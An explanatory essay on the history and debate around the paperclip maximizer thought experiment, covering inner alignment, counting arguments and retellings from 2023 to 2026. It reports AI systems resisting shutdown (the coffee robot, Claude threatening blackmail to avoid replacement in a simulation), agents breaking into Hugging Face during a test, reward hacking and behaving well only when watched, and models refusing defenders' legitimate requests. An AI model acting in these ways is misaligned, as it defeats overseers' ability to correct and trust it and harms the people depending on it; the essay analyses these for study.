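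The paperclips in this account stand for anything that is worthless "even from a very cosmopolitan perspective", meaning that even someone who tried hard to appreciate alien kinds of value would find none in them. Nobody instructed the machine to make them.

Yudkowsky said the paperclip example had become "a little bit distorted in being whispered on", until it was about a factory's AI taking over the universe. He objected that the first artificial general intelligence would come from a research lab trying to build it, just as the first airplane didn't assemble itself in a junk heap. He added that the people in such labs "are not dumb enough" to tell their AI to make paperclips, make money or end all war, and he dismissed such stories as film plots.

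LeCun said much the same about stupid makers the following year, but took it as a reason not to worry. Yudkowsky thought sensible people could still end up with the disaster, because it is technically difficult to give an AI a particular goal, have it keep that goal and have it act on that goal in the real world. If they fail, the AI does something random instead.

Harris replied with a summary in which people put a goal into the machine, such as curing Alzheimer's disease, and it pursues that goal in ways they didn't predict. This is close to the picture Yudkowsky had just criticized. Yudkowsky answered that he agreed with most of it, though he would have liked to add a "giant pack of careful definitions", and went on to Russell's coffee robot. It isn't surprising that other people missed the distinction when Yudkowsky himself let it go so easily.

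Yudkowsky repeated the complaint in a tweet that December, describing the example as "utter alignment failure of a superintelligence". The failure leaves the machine with a utility function that looks random to us and "whose maximum utility per gram" happens to lie in tiny molecular structures that resemble paperclips. In October 2022 he complained again on Twitter, now using the term inner alignment, and called the lesson people usually draw "false and not valuable". In February 2023 he offered $200 for his original message, which he remembered as being about "losing control of an AI's utility function".

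### How training could produce a goal nobody chose

The words "per gram" in the 2018 tweet are the key to how a sensible training process could end in tiny molecules.

Suppose engineers want a system to satisfy people, and they reward it for exactly that. The intended goal gives one point for each satisfied 70 kg person. Training adjusts the system until it scores well and leaves it with an internal measure that also gives one point for each satisfied person. But this measure depends on some feature of satisfied people that a certain one-milligram structure happens to share very faintly, so it gives the structure a thousandth of a point.

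| What the system could bring about | Points under the intended goal | Points under the learned goal | Does training offer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One satisfied person (70 kg) | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| One dissatisfied person (70 kg) | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| One structure (1 mg) | 0 | 0.001 | No |
| 70 kg of structures | 0 | 70,000 | No |

The last row converts 70 kg to 70,000,000 milligrams and multiplies by 0.001 to get 70,000. Under the learned goal, a gram of structures is worth one point, while a gram of satisfied person is worth about 0.000014 points.

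During training, the system only chooses between outcomes such as leaving somebody satisfied or annoyed. The learned goal and the intended goal rank those outcomes in the same order, so a system with either goal would behave the same way and earn the same reward. The engineers therefore see no error to correct. The difference appears only when the system can manufacture the structures. It then has a reason to use a person's weight in matter for something 70,000 times better by its learned goal.

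A fainter resemblance wouldn't help much, because the structures together beat the person as long as each scores more than one seventy-millionth of a point. The system could also know that its makers would be appalled. The makers rewarded the right thing, so outer alignment has succeeded and inner alignment has failed.

The example assumes that the scores add up without limit. If the learned measure gave the structures half a point in total, however many there were, the system would prefer the person. The example also assumes that the system's goal concerns what exists in the world rather than, for example, how the system behaves in a conversation. The engineers could expose the problem by offering the system a choice between a satisfied person and a kilogram of the structures, which it would score at 1,000 points. But they would have to think of those structures, out of everything that can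 be made from matter, and a system that recognized the test could choose the person anyway.

Yudkowsky argues that we shouldn't expect a clever system to correct a mistaken goal as it corrects a mistaken belief. When you have a wrong belief, he writes in a passage that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes, "reality hits back at your wrong predictions". For example, a robot that believes a closed door is open will walk into it. Nothing similar happens to a robot whose goal agrees with its makers' goal in every case it has met but differs in cases it hasn't.

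Yudkowsky once gave a longer and messier account of how this could happen in a laboratory. Researchers are training an AI to do something reasonable, perhaps to obey orders safely. It misbehaves now and then, and they patch each problem they see, so the strategies that survive are harder to see. Eventually the system seems to get the idea and behaves well, because it now understands people well enough to predict what they will reward. The programmers detect and shut down six bad goals but miss a seventh. The system ends up maximizing something that grew out of a goal that may once have concerned "a reward signal counter on a GPU", a number on a computer chip. Yudkowsky adds only at the very end that the best arrangement of matter for this goal might happen to look like a paperclip.

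Some of the researchers in Yudkowsky's account know of a safer design but don't use it because it is much less powerful. When one of them says to slow down, another points out that foreign rivals have stolen the code. Yudkowsky remarks that he would have run away screaming two years earlier. His account replaces the fool who asks for paperclips with several people who are reckless under pressure, which is a more believable failure but still a human one.

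### From paperclips to squiggles

The complaint confused even readers who knew the subject well. In January 2023 a LessWrong user who had seen the October tweets wrote that they had made him question his "own sanity". The paperclip example was in Bostrom's book, in the blog Wait But Why's popular introduction to AI risk, and, with stamps instead of paperclips, in AI safety educator Rob Miles's videos. He asked what was wrong with the example and why everybody used it if it was wrong.

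The best answer he got was that Yudkowsky's AI builders "were aiming for a more useful goal", and the system happened to end up pursuing paperclips. Another respondent distinguished the bad lesson, that people will ask for something dumb and get it, from a useful one, that anyone who gives a powerful machine a goal has to be extraordinarily precise. A third thought the factory version did practical harm, since people who rightly reject it as unrealistic may then reject AI risk altogether.

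Someone who had just read the explanation asked whether the idea was that people tell the AI to do valuable things and it concludes that paperclips are good value for money. This version again makes the machine stupid, because it misjudges what people want, and it appeared within a few lines of the correction.

LessWrong's editors tried to solve the problem by renaming the forum's entry on the paperclip maximizer. By April 2023 it was called "Squiggle Maximizer", with the old name in brackets, and its machine maximized "paperclip-shaped-molecular-squiggles". According to a historical note in the entry, many people had thought the example was about an AI told to manufacture paperclips, and so about outer alignment, when it was meant to illustrate a failure of inner alignment: people gave the AI one goal, but its internal processes settled on another that looks arbitrary to us. Raymond Arnold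 probably made the change, judging by the edit sizes that LessWrong lists.

The entry's account of the example's origin changed too. Successive versions on LessWrong attribute it to Bostrom, then to conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom around 2003, and finally to a first mention by Yudkowsky on the Extropians list. The historical note at first stated as fact that inner alignment was "the originally intended lesson". An editor then changed this to "Yudkowsky has since stated" that it was, which is as much as anyone can document.

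The text of LessWrong's entry was only partly changed to fit the new name. The April 2023 version still describes a machine that tries to increase "the number of paperclips" and turns the Earth into paperclip factories. The entry concludes that a dependably safe AI would have to be "programmed explicitly with human values", or with the ability to infer them. This wording fits a machine whose goals are specified. The conclusion doesn't mention the difficulty of getting a trained system to adopt human values, though a reader who took the historical note seriously would want to know how that could be done.

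Several users objected to the change. One wrote that it might help spread awareness of squiggles but otherwise made no sense, because the paperclip maximizer, as people usually understand it, makes literal paperclips and so is not a squiggle maximizer. The two ideas had once shared a name, but this user called that "just etymology". Another said the paperclip story was a good one for newcomers, who understand at once that you tell the AI to make paperclips and it turns the universe into paperclips. He said he had never seen an argument that molecular squiggles were more likely than any other outcome.

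The strongest complaint was that the editors had removed a distinct idea from the record. The entry is also a label for forum posts, so discussions of the older idea now appear under the new name. They include a 2016 link to *The Economist*'s article and a 2017 post about the clicker game, neither of which has anything to do with molecules. The complaint seems right, because a machine that does what its owners asked, without any limit on what it uses up, is a different danger from a machine with a goal its makers never wanted. A reader may need both ideas, and the editors could have kept an entry for each.

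The complaint also changed as people passed it on. A later LessWrong post, *The flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment*, presents Yudkowsky as "regretting his original formulation" because it led to a "bastardized version", but he had told Harris that the original was sound and the retelling distorted it. The post correctly describes the underlying problem, that nobody knows how to give these systems the values we want. Yet its example again involves someone ordering paperclips, warning that we don't know how to ask for ten without getting a massacre.

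### What the record supports

Yudkowsky's memory of the occasion fits the evidence well. The title of the thread where he posted his March 2003 message suggests the sort of sentiment he described to Harris, and the paperclips in that message are already worthless by human standards.

But Yudkowsky didn't say in that thread where the goal came from, and he didn't mention the molecules either. The one design he named there, AIXI-tl, doesn't pick up a random goal in training, because it is defined to pursue reward. That is slight evidence against the account he gave later, though he may have chosen AIXI-tl only to show that something without feelings could be dangerous.

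Yudkowsky's 2008 description of an AI "tiling the galaxy with tiny smiling faces" is better evidence in his favor. LessWrong lists it among similar thought experiments, as a case where smiles stand in for human happiness. By 2008 at the latest, then, he had published the idea of a goal best met by making a vast number of small, worthless objects that nobody wanted. In the texts found so far, he had not yet applied the idea to paperclips.

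He believes there is one. The message he offered $200 for was supposed to be on either the Extropians list or SL4, and to describe an AI whose utility function "ends up having its most efficient fulfiller at tiny molecules shaped like paperclips". Finding it would settle the matter, but nobody has publicly claimed the money. A LessWrong user later used the AI model Claude to search for paperclips in both archives before March 2003, including SL4's 21,302 messages, and found none. But the search overlooked his SL4 message of February 2004, so it could also have missed an earlier one.

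The term inner alignment dates from 2019, after Yudkowsky made his complaint, and fits it only loosely. He told Harris that it is hard to get a goal into an AI, hard to make it keep the goal and hard to make it carry the goal out. His worry would therefore cover a machine that learned exactly the right goal in training and then lost it while rewriting its own code. LessWrong's historical note made the complaint seem neater than it was in 2018.

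"Whispered on" also doesn't describe how the factory got into the story, because Bostrom put it there himself. His 2003 version is much closer to what Yudkowsky says he meant, but it involves a design mistake and no training.

Yudkowsky may well have been thinking of a goal nobody chose, but readers couldn't have learned that from what he published about paperclips in 2003. The problem was more that he explained the idea late than that it got lost in the retelling. One person who answered the puzzled user in 2023 wondered why, if nearly everyone had misread such an important metaphor, its author had waited a decade to object. Another commenter blamed the habit of always using the same metaphor, arguing that listeners misunderstand any single example in some way, but that the misunderstandings tend to cancel out when they hear several different ones.

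### Would a learned goal be so arbitrary?

Yudkowsky could be right about the machines even if he is wrong about the history. The toy example with the structures shows that training could leave a system with a goal best satisfied by something worthless. It doesn't show how likely this is, which has been the subject of most of the argument since 2023.

In July 2024 the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that it might be. As AIs become more intelligent, he said, they represent the world in more compressed ways, as a physicist replaces a long table of measurements with a short equation. An AI also has to represent its goals, so the same pressure should make them simpler. The simplest goals look a lot like squiggle maximization, because a rule that scores each small piece of matter separately and adds up the scores is much shorter to write down than a description of what makes a civilization worth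 living in. Ngo allowed that the pressure toward compression might stop at very high intelligence.

Readers raised the good objection that compression is supposed to preserve what it compresses, so a smarter AI should express the goal it already has more economically rather than replace it. Ngo replied that he didn't think goals and beliefs were cleanly separate. Wanting something is often hard to distinguish from deeply believing that it would be good, and people simplify their moral views much as they simplify their other beliefs.

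Another reader pointed out that a dog is more intelligent than a single-celled paramecium and has more complicated goals, and that people have more complicated goals than dogs. The mathematician Terence Tao wants to prove theorems that most people can't understand. More intelligence may compress each goal, but it also makes new ones possible. This seems to count against Ngo's conclusion, although evolution differs from training and may not be a guide to it.

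Yudkowsky didn't rely on Ngo's argument. He replied that it didn't matter whether the squiggles were small or simple, only that the result had no value even to someone with very broad sympathies. An AI might equally well build giant mechanical clocks. Smallness was only a guess, but a reasonable one, because if each object scores one point, an AI scores the most by making each object as small as it can be and still count. When Ngo asked for a number, Yudkowsky suggested that perhaps one in four uncontrolled superintelligences would spend most of their resources on tiny squiggles. He had never considered the question before that day, and thought the figure might be wrong by a factor of ten or even a hundred. He also wouldn't be shocked if the superintelligences' goals turned out far more complicated than human ones.

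The name "squiggle maximizer" therefore draws attention to the part of the idea that matters least to Yudkowsky's argument, which requires only that the outcome the machine rates highest be worthless to us.

### Counting goals

Many people expect a learned goal to turn out badly because there are vastly more bad goals than good ones. The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticized this kind of reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They were responding to an argument about scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training in order to pursue other goals later. Carlsmith had set out the argument that training is more likely to produce a schemer than an honest system, because schemers can score well with almost any goal while honest systems need fairly specific ones. Belrose and Pope's criticism applies equally to anyone who infers from the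 toy example that most systems will end up wanting structures.

They answered with a parody of the counting argument. Researchers once trained a neural network on 992 addition problems using numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems, so a network could learn the 992 answers and give any answers to the rest. Nearly every function that fits the training problems gets most of the others wrong. By the counting argument, the network should have memorized its examples and failed on new ones, but it learned to add.

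The bad networks exist, but ordinary training doesn't end up at them. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced some that were almost perfect on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones, and these were often very similar to the networks that ordinary training finds. Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that you should treat all possibilities as equally likely if you have no reason to favor any of them. The rule works for dice because people make dice so that each side is equally likely to come up. Applied freely, it can give any event a fifty percent chance, since the event either happens or doesn't.

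This is a strong reply to bare counting. One commenter objected that the reply relies on hindsight, because researchers worked hard to find methods that avoid memorization and nobody has yet done the same for scheming. The objection is partly right, but it concedes that we can learn little from the number of bad outcomes until we know the method. A more serious problem for the reply is that a new addition problem closely resembles the old ones. The two goals in the toy example lead to the same choices in all cases that resemble training, and differ only when the system can make something that training never offered.

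Belrose and Pope also argue that it may be a mistake to imagine a goal inside the system at all. In their view, a network learns a collection of habits suited to different situations, and "goal" is a word people use to summarize them. They imagine a hospital planning system in which a language model proposes plans for operations and a second network picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. Even if the system could choose from an enormous number of plans, they expect it would find oddities that fool the second network, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, but wouldn't blackmail the hospital's administrator.

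An operating room that people clean forever is rather like a squiggle, because it is worthless to the hospital but scores very well on a learned measure. It is harmless by comparison, though, because the system isn't looking for ways to get more of it. Yudkowsky's argument requires both that the maximum of a learned measure can be very strange and that a trained system would pursue that maximum across the world. The hospital example supports the first claim and counts against the second.

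*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a later post, explained the trouble with counting using Bertrand's paradox. In this puzzle, you draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the edge, and then draw a straight line across the circle at random. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is undefined until someone specifies how to choose the line. It is 1/3 if you choose the line's two ends at random on the circle, 1/2 if you choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to that radius, and 1/4 if you choose the line's midpoint at random anywhere inside the circle.

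The same goes for a "randomly rolled" utility function. You could count goals by the objects they reward, by the length of the shortest program that states them, or by the network settings that produce them, and each method would give a different share of bad goals. A commenter replied that friendly goals would be a tiny share under almost any of these methods, unless you deliberately built human values into the counting. The author answered that probably very few of the possible sets of DNA for a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet legs are common among such creatures because evolution favored them. Training is also a selection process, and it might or might not favor decent goals in the same way.

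Unlike Belrose and Pope, this author still gave counting arguments some weight, but less the further they are from how engineers train a system. The commenter agreed that the answer depends almost entirely on the details of training, so the two were closer than their opening positions suggest. Yudkowsky's phrase "randomly rolled", from his December 2018 tweet, fairly describes how such a goal might look to us but poorly describes how training would produce it.

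### How wrong a goal has to be

Yudkowsky has argued that training an AI to have nearly the right goal may not be enough, because human value is fragile. If the goal left out one part of human value, such as boredom, a powerful optimizer might replay a single wonderful experience forever.

Carlsmith sets out the best general argument he has seen for this. A slightly wrong measure and the right one may agree closely on familiar options, but a very powerful optimizer searches a far larger range, and somewhere in that range the two measures stop agreeing. The option that scores highest on the wrong measure is then no better by the right measure than one picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter is usually worth nothing. Carlsmith doesn't find the argument conclusive, since someone still has to explain when and why the measures would stop agreeing. He also cites the AI researcher Katja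 Grace, who noticed that Yudkowsky's examples of slightly different values are all rather special.

The toy example supports that last point. A learned goal that gave a satisfied person 0.9 points and the structures nothing would be off by a tenth of a point and do no harm, because the system would still fill the world with satisfied people. The dangerous goal was off by only a thousandth of a point, on one object. The size of an error is a poor guide to its harm, which depends on whether the error gives points to something worthless and easy to make.

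Carlsmith's main worry is that if small differences in values are always fatal under extreme optimization, this applies to differences between people as well. Some of his friends would be content with endless repeated bliss, which Yudkowsky thinks would destroy nearly everything of value. Two utilitarians with slightly different definitions of pleasure would each want to fill the universe with something the other found worthless. By this reasoning, most humans would be paperclip maximizers by one another's standards. Carlsmith thinks a great many people would do much better than a paperclip maximizer. If he is right, some differences in values are not fatal even under extreme optimization, and whether the differences between people and a trained AI are of that kind is an open question.

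The argument reached a larger audience in 2025, when Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to its website, an AI would steer toward something other than what its training rewarded "because there are many ways to perform well in training." The toy example made the same point, and Belrose and Pope had disputed this step of the argument. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* complained that the book offers an analogy with evolution instead of evidence, and no theory that data could contradict.

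That is partly fair. Nobody can directly test a claim about what a system will pursue once it has options that no one can yet give it. But researchers can test the smaller claim that training may reward one thing and teach another. Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to play a video game in which it had to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned to go right, whether the coin was there or not. When the coin appeared somewhere else in just a few percent of the training games, the AI learned to go for the coin. It is encouraging that the AI learned none of the countless bizarre goals that would have fitted those games equally well, but the researchers did have to know that the coin was the thing to move.

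## Retellings and real systems, 2023 to 2026

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people who heard the paperclip story could compare its machine with a chatbot they had used themselves, which usually understood what they meant. People who retold the story mostly didn't portray the machine as hateful, but they nearly always had someone tell it to make paperclips.

### Somebody still orders the paperclips

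David Wheeler (2023) wrote in *Human extinction from alignment problems*, a comment on the software news site LWN, that he worried about extinction in the long term, though not from the AI of the day. He didn't expect a machine to become "evil". He wrote that computers do what people tell them to do, and that people are bad at saying precisely what they mean. Within a few lines of rejecting malice, he described someone telling an AI to make as many paperclips as it can.

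*OpenAI's value on human destruction short circuits*, a September 2024 Reuters column by Jonathan Guilford, names the paperclip maximizer's manufacturer "ACME Office Supplies". Its engineers unveil a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and the machine turns every molecule on Earth into them. ACME is also the company whose rockets and traps fail the coyote in the *Road Runner* cartoons, so the name doesn't suggest careful engineering.

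Guilford was mainly writing about the price of OpenAI, which was trying to raise money at a valuation of $150 billion. He argued that a single-minded capitalist could rationally accept some risk of extinction if the prize were large enough. OpenAI had capped its first investors' profits at 100 times their stake, and he calculated that a similar cap at the new price would take effect only when the company was worth $15 trillion. That is just over $45,000 for each American, while US government agencies value a life at about $11 million. On those figures, a gain of $15 trillion would offset about a 0.4% chance of killing every American, though the gain would go to the investors while everyone shared the risk. ACME's owners knowingly take such a gamble, which makes them more believable than a manager who never thought about what he was asking for.

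*The Misfit Prodigy*, Tom Ough's chapter about Bostrom in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025), combines two versions of the story. Ough writes that Bostrom imagined an AI "tasked with improving the output of a paperclip factory", then quotes him on how it turns the Earth and "increasing portions of space into paperclip manufacturing facilities". The quotation comes from Bostrom's 2003 paper, but the factory comes from his 2014 book. A reader would think that Bostrom had told one continuous story about a business order. Bostrom reproduces the chapter on his own website, so he presumably has no strong objection to it.

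Vox's podcast series *Good Robot* shows that people outside journalism also kept the order in the story. Its host, Julia Longoria, asked people at a gathering of the community around LessWrong about the paperclip maximizer. The resulting episode also went out as The TED AI Show's *The magic intelligence in the sky* (2025). The machine in it has no trouble understanding people ("You understand love", "You just don't care about it"), and it fights being turned off only because it couldn't then make paperclips.

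That is an excellent short answer to Pinker's charge that the machine must be an imbecile. But the episode also opens with an AI that has been given "a simple goal", and Longoria says she heard that the task was deliberately ridiculous, to show that a superintelligence would follow its instructions to the letter. Yudkowsky was at the gathering, and she interviewed him, but his own readers were still telling the version he had complained about six years earlier.

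Longoria preferred a comparison from the writer Brian Christian. A little girl sweeps a dirty floor and her father praises her. She tips the dirt back onto the floor and sweeps it up again, hoping for more praise. Her father rewarded sweeping when he wanted a clean floor, so this is a failure of outer alignment, but it comes from training rather than from an order. The harm is minor, and nobody has to be evil or stupid for it to happen. The girl may know perfectly well that her father wants the floor clean.

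*Paperclips and the End of the World* (2026), published by the education and research company TDWI, is a more technical account. Its machine acts "Not out of malice" but on "a single goal" that somebody has given it. The lesson is that it is hard to specify what people want. TDWI supports this with examples of smaller failures. Engineers trained a simulated robot to move forward quickly, and it grew very tall and fell over, which covered the distance without any running. A game-playing program found a bug that gave it unlimited points and stopped playing the game. Both systems did very well on the wrong measure of success.

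Near the end, TDWI raises the different problem of a model that has learned to behave well only while people watch it. A perfect specification wouldn't solve this, because the model could satisfy the specification during testing and pursue something else afterwards. TDWI's version of the paperclip story can't explain how this could happen, because the machine in the story has exactly the goal that somebody gave it.

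Others used the order as the start of a joke or a fable. In *Let's make paperclips!*, Venkat Arun says that the AI "need not hate humanity". Someone gives it the objective, and Arun then suggests that a world committed to making paperclips might be surprisingly rich. Jim Nielsen (2026), in *Is AI the Paperclip?*, quotes the writer Nicholas Carr, who thinks the story is really about people and that they are stripping the world of resources to maximize AI.

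Two more tellings from 2026 follow the same pattern. One is an essay on the website Human Progress about HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The other is a post by the security writer Daniel Miessler (2026), *The OpenAI Hack Was a Mini Paperclip Maximizer*. That makes nine since 2023, and in all nine somebody gives the machine its goal. None makes the machine hateful, but only five say explicitly that it isn't evil. The other four, by Guilford, Ough, Nielsen and Miessler, don't raise the question. Chen had already made this denial in 2014, when she told her readers not to expect an evil robot overlord. Nine tellings are too few to represent all those in circulation, but they show that writers still have someone give the machine its goal, despite Yudkowsky's complaint.

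| Telling | Who chose the goal? | Does the machine understand people? | What is its motive? | What causes the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilford, 2024 | ACME's engineers | Open | Paperclips | A gamble for profit |
| Ough, 2025 | Whoever runs the factory, by implication | Open | More output | A machine that improves itself to serve its goal |
| *Good Robot*, 2025 | "We" do | Yes, including love | Paperclips | Obedience to the letter, without concern for people |
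| TDWI, 2026 | Its designers | Doubtful; it takes the goal literally | Paperclips, without malice | A goal that leaves out what designers wanted |
| Human Progress, 2026 | Its programmers | Open | Coffee or paperclips, without malice | Foolish design, if there is any harm |

### Titanium cubes and ten million strange things

Yudkowsky and Soares had a whole book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which to explain where an unwanted goal might come from. "Orthogonality", in the book's online supplement, repeats Yudkowsky's argument about a civilization paid in paperclips but replaces the paperclips with microscopic titanium cubes. Hardly anyone will imagine that a factory manager asked for the cubes.

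They add that a machine with this goal could "ace a written exam on ethics". It could judge better than people can which action does the most good, and then take the action that makes the most cubes.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that none of this tells us which goals an AI will have. Their argument about goals is in the book's fourth chapter and relies on gradient descent, the procedure that trains modern AI by repeatedly making small changes to the numbers inside a network in whatever direction improves its score. In their view, the only preferences this makes disproportionately easy to instill are "complex, weird, and unintended ones", even if the engineers asked for something sensible. The paperclip texts of 2003 lacked this explanation, but it depends on the same claims about training that Belrose and Pope had disputed.

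The machine described in "Instrumental Convergence", from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, may care about as many as ten million "strange things" rather than a single goal. Keeping people happy and free would not be the best way to get any of them. The danger is "not malice, but indifference". The machine would protect itself for the same reason as the coffee-fetching robot, because it could not pursue its goals if it were switched off.

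Giving the machine ten million goals answers Pinker's complaint that the scare stories always give it only one, but it also makes the argument harder to follow. It is easy to see why a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips has no use for people. With ten million goals, the listener has to accept that none of them would give the machine a reason to keep people around.

Yudkowsky and Soares come close to addressing this difficulty in a dialogue between two birds who believe that a nest ought to contain a prime number of stones. One bird asks whether rich aliens couldn't spare a little of their wealth for correct nests. The other answers that correct nests wouldn't be even a low priority for the aliens. This is a good reply about nests, which only those birds care about, but it is less obviously right about people, because companies train today's systems on human writing and reward them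 for pleasing users. Some of a machine's strange goals might therefore involve people, for better or worse.

Several reviewers kept the point about goals. Transformer's *Book Review* criticizes the book but reports that we "are unable to reliably control" what such systems pursue. On the blog I'd Rather Be Writing, *Book review* explains that researchers can "grow" an AI but can't program it exactly, so they never quite know how it will turn out.

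*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* accepts another argument, that nobody knows at what point AI becomes superintelligent. The reviewer concludes that the danger would probably come from recklessness, and finds this "much more plausible" than someone deliberately building a paperclip maximizer. So even a careful reader of Yudkowsky's book thought of the paperclip maximizer as something a person would build on purpose.

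### A chatbot would ask how many you need

*The flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment* includes a version in which John asks an AI named Mary for as many paperclips as it can get. Mary takes him literally, drains his bank account, trades Bitcoin to raise more money, and eventually turns the Eiffel Tower into paperclips. Chatbot users would expect Mary to ask what John needs the paperclips for, or to suggest buying a large box of them.

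A post on the forum Hacker News, *What to think of the Paperclip Maximizer thought experiment 21 years later?*, gives a technical version of this objection. Engineers don't build a single absolute goal into a language model. They train it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), then to produce the text that best answers an instruction, and they try to teach it what not to say. Users then direct it with prompts. The writer thinks the paperclip maximizer "feels outdated", but doesn't think such systems are safe.

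*Where I'm at with AI risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised similar doubts about the coffee robot. It accepted that a superintelligence could have a simple, dumb goal, but asked why training wouldn't produce "constrained, complex, human-like goals". The post argued that most people who want coffee don't want to murder anyone to get it, and that training would presumably penalize an AI heavily for killing everyone.

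The objection succeeds against the story of the literal-minded machine. Language models could interpret loosely worded requests before anyone had built a superintelligence, so a story in which a brilliant machine misunderstands "as many as you can" is out of date, and Pinker was right to find it implausible. The objection also weakens the idea that engineers must write down everything people value before a machine can know any of it.

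But it doesn't work against a machine that understands the request and has another goal. The cube maker that gets top marks on the ethics exam would understand John's request perfectly. Engineers also can't penalize an AI for killing everyone, because no AI does so in training. They can penalize it for describing a murder approvingly, or for harming a character in a simulation, and hope that it learns the general rule. It may well learn that rule, but it may instead learn to avoid behavior that trainers notice. It would then earn the same rewards until it met a case that the trainers couldn't see.

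On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Spencer Greenberg asked Soares why we shouldn't take hope from the fact that chatbots seem to be trying to help and mostly succeed. Soares began his answer with the book's comparison between training and human evolution. The HAL essay argues that domestic animals are a better comparison. Breeders choose the friendly and obedient animals to reproduce, and AI companies do much the same with their models.

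The breeding comparison seems fairer to the companies, because engineers, unlike evolution, have an aim and can look at what they have produced and try again. But breeders select for behavior they can observe, and a sheepdog never gets the chance to do something that no earlier sheepdog could, while an AI whose abilities keep growing will get such chances.

Language models also refuse many harmful requests, which counts against any version in which the machine simply obeys. ACME's AI might decline its engineers' order. But a refusal is less reassuring as evidence of what a model is trying to achieve. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. According to Miessler, the defenders asked models from OpenAI and Anthropic for help, but the models refused, so they had to use an open Chinese one. A request to investigate an attack can look much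 like a request to carry one out. The models had learned to refuse a type of request, and here that hindered the people trying to prevent harm.

It is harder to say whether these systems have goals. *Book Review*, in the newsletter Changing Lanes, describes an experiment in which models judged some work positively about 74% of the time. When experimenters gave them the same work again, with no memory of the first round, and told them that positive judgments would lead to "punishment", the figure fell to 3%. The reviewer concluded that the models were adjusting their judgments to the consequences they anticipated, which was "not yet a goal" but a step toward one.

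Something other than the work's quality seems to have decided the verdict, since the work hadn't changed. But the models may only have responded to the word "punishment" as people in books and conversations usually do. The coffee argument requires a system that keeps aiming at the same result while its circumstances change, not just a single response of this kind.

### HAL, a reward of zero and a blackmail letter

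The Human Progress essay is mostly an attack on the coffee argument. Its author first states the argument fairly, saying that it needs "no malice, no lust for power, no emotions at all", then accuses people who accept it of seeing themselves in the machine. The author argues that we assume HAL must fear death because we evolved to fear it. This explains well why the scene in which HAL begs for its life is so moving, but it doesn't answer an argument that the author has already said requires no emotions.

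The essay is stronger on what sort of goal a machine has. A chess program tries to win, but its goal covers only one game or even one move, and no chess program resists being switched off just before checkmate. The author wants designers to give machines goals that apply only while the machine is running and are always subject to further instructions. Designers could also add a rule that sets the machine's reward to zero if it resists shutdown.

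The rule works in the coffee model as long as shutdown is only a small risk. A robot that leaves its switch alone expects 0.98 of a coffee, and one that disables it gets nothing. But suppose the robot is in HAL's position and its owner is already on the way to turn it off. Going quietly is now worth 0, because the coffee will never arrive. Resisting is also worth 0 if the rule catches it. If there is one chance in twenty that the rule misses it and the robot delivers the coffee, resisting is worth

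0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05

and the robot resists. The rule stops working at the moment its designers need it. They could repair this by making detected resistance cost 1 instead of merely earning nothing, which would lower the value of resisting to −0.90. They would still have to define resistance and make sure that training gave the machine the goal they had in mind.

The same writer returned to the coffee line in May 2026 in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, arguing that instrumental convergence rests on disputed assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. But the coffee argument is about what a clever machine would do if it already had a motive, fetching the coffee, so it doesn't assume that a machine acquires motives by becoming clever. People can still reasonably dispute whether real systems have goals that last long enough to make resistance worthwhile.

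The writer is more worried about evolution, with good reason. If AI systems copied themselves with variations and nobody controlled the copying, the ones best at avoiding deletion would become more common, as bacteria that resist antibiotics do. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish this situation from one in which people act as breeders. They think AI able to evolve could be dangerous long before it reached human-level intelligence. Unlike the coffee robot, such a machine could have a built-in drive to survive, and a story that gave it one would be accurate.

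People who believe that AI already has a survival drive can point to a simulation in which Anthropic's model Claude handled e-mail for an invented company. An executive planned to replace Claude that afternoon. Claude found evidence in his messages that he was having an affair, and threatened to expose the affair unless he canceled the plan.

The HAL essay explains this as role-play. Language models are very good at continuing a story, and blackmail was the obvious next step in this one. The story included a secret, a deadline and colleagues who wrote about the coming shutdown as though a friend were about to die. The essay quotes Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, who compares such results to putting a model in a romance novel and getting romance back.

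Claude may therefore have written the letter because it had a drive to survive, because it was protecting its ability to do its job, or because it was playing a character. Experimenters could tell these explanations apart by changing the story. Role-play would be favored if the blackmail stopped when the office became dull and nobody mourned. The coffee argument would be favored if the blackmail stopped when the replacement was certain to do the job equally well, since Bostrom pointed out that a machine concerned only with its task can leave the task to a reliable copy. A machine that wanted to live would object in both cases.

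The essay concedes that a model only role-playing a deceiver can do the same damage as one that means to deceive, and it opposes giving today's agents free access to anyone's e-mail or bank account. If the role-play explanation is right, stories about HAL and Skynet may have contributed to the problem, because models learn from human writing, including these stories of how a machine behaves when someone tries to turn it off.

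### The incidents of 2026

After the break-in at Hugging Face, Fortune's headline *Greg Brockman on the week two OpenAI AI models went rogue* (2026) gave the malice reading, or something close to it. "Went rogue" suggests that the models turned against the people in charge of them and abandoned their task for one they chose themselves.

Miessler took almost the opposite view. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, and he wrote that they had instructions to do whatever it took to win. To him this was the paperclip story come true, because the AI "actually did what it was asked". He thought an AI that came up with its own goal "would be a separate problem". Yudkowsky would say the paperclip story was about that separate problem. Miessler also thought the limits on how to win, obvious to any person, were not obvious to the AI, which makes the break-in a failure of understanding.

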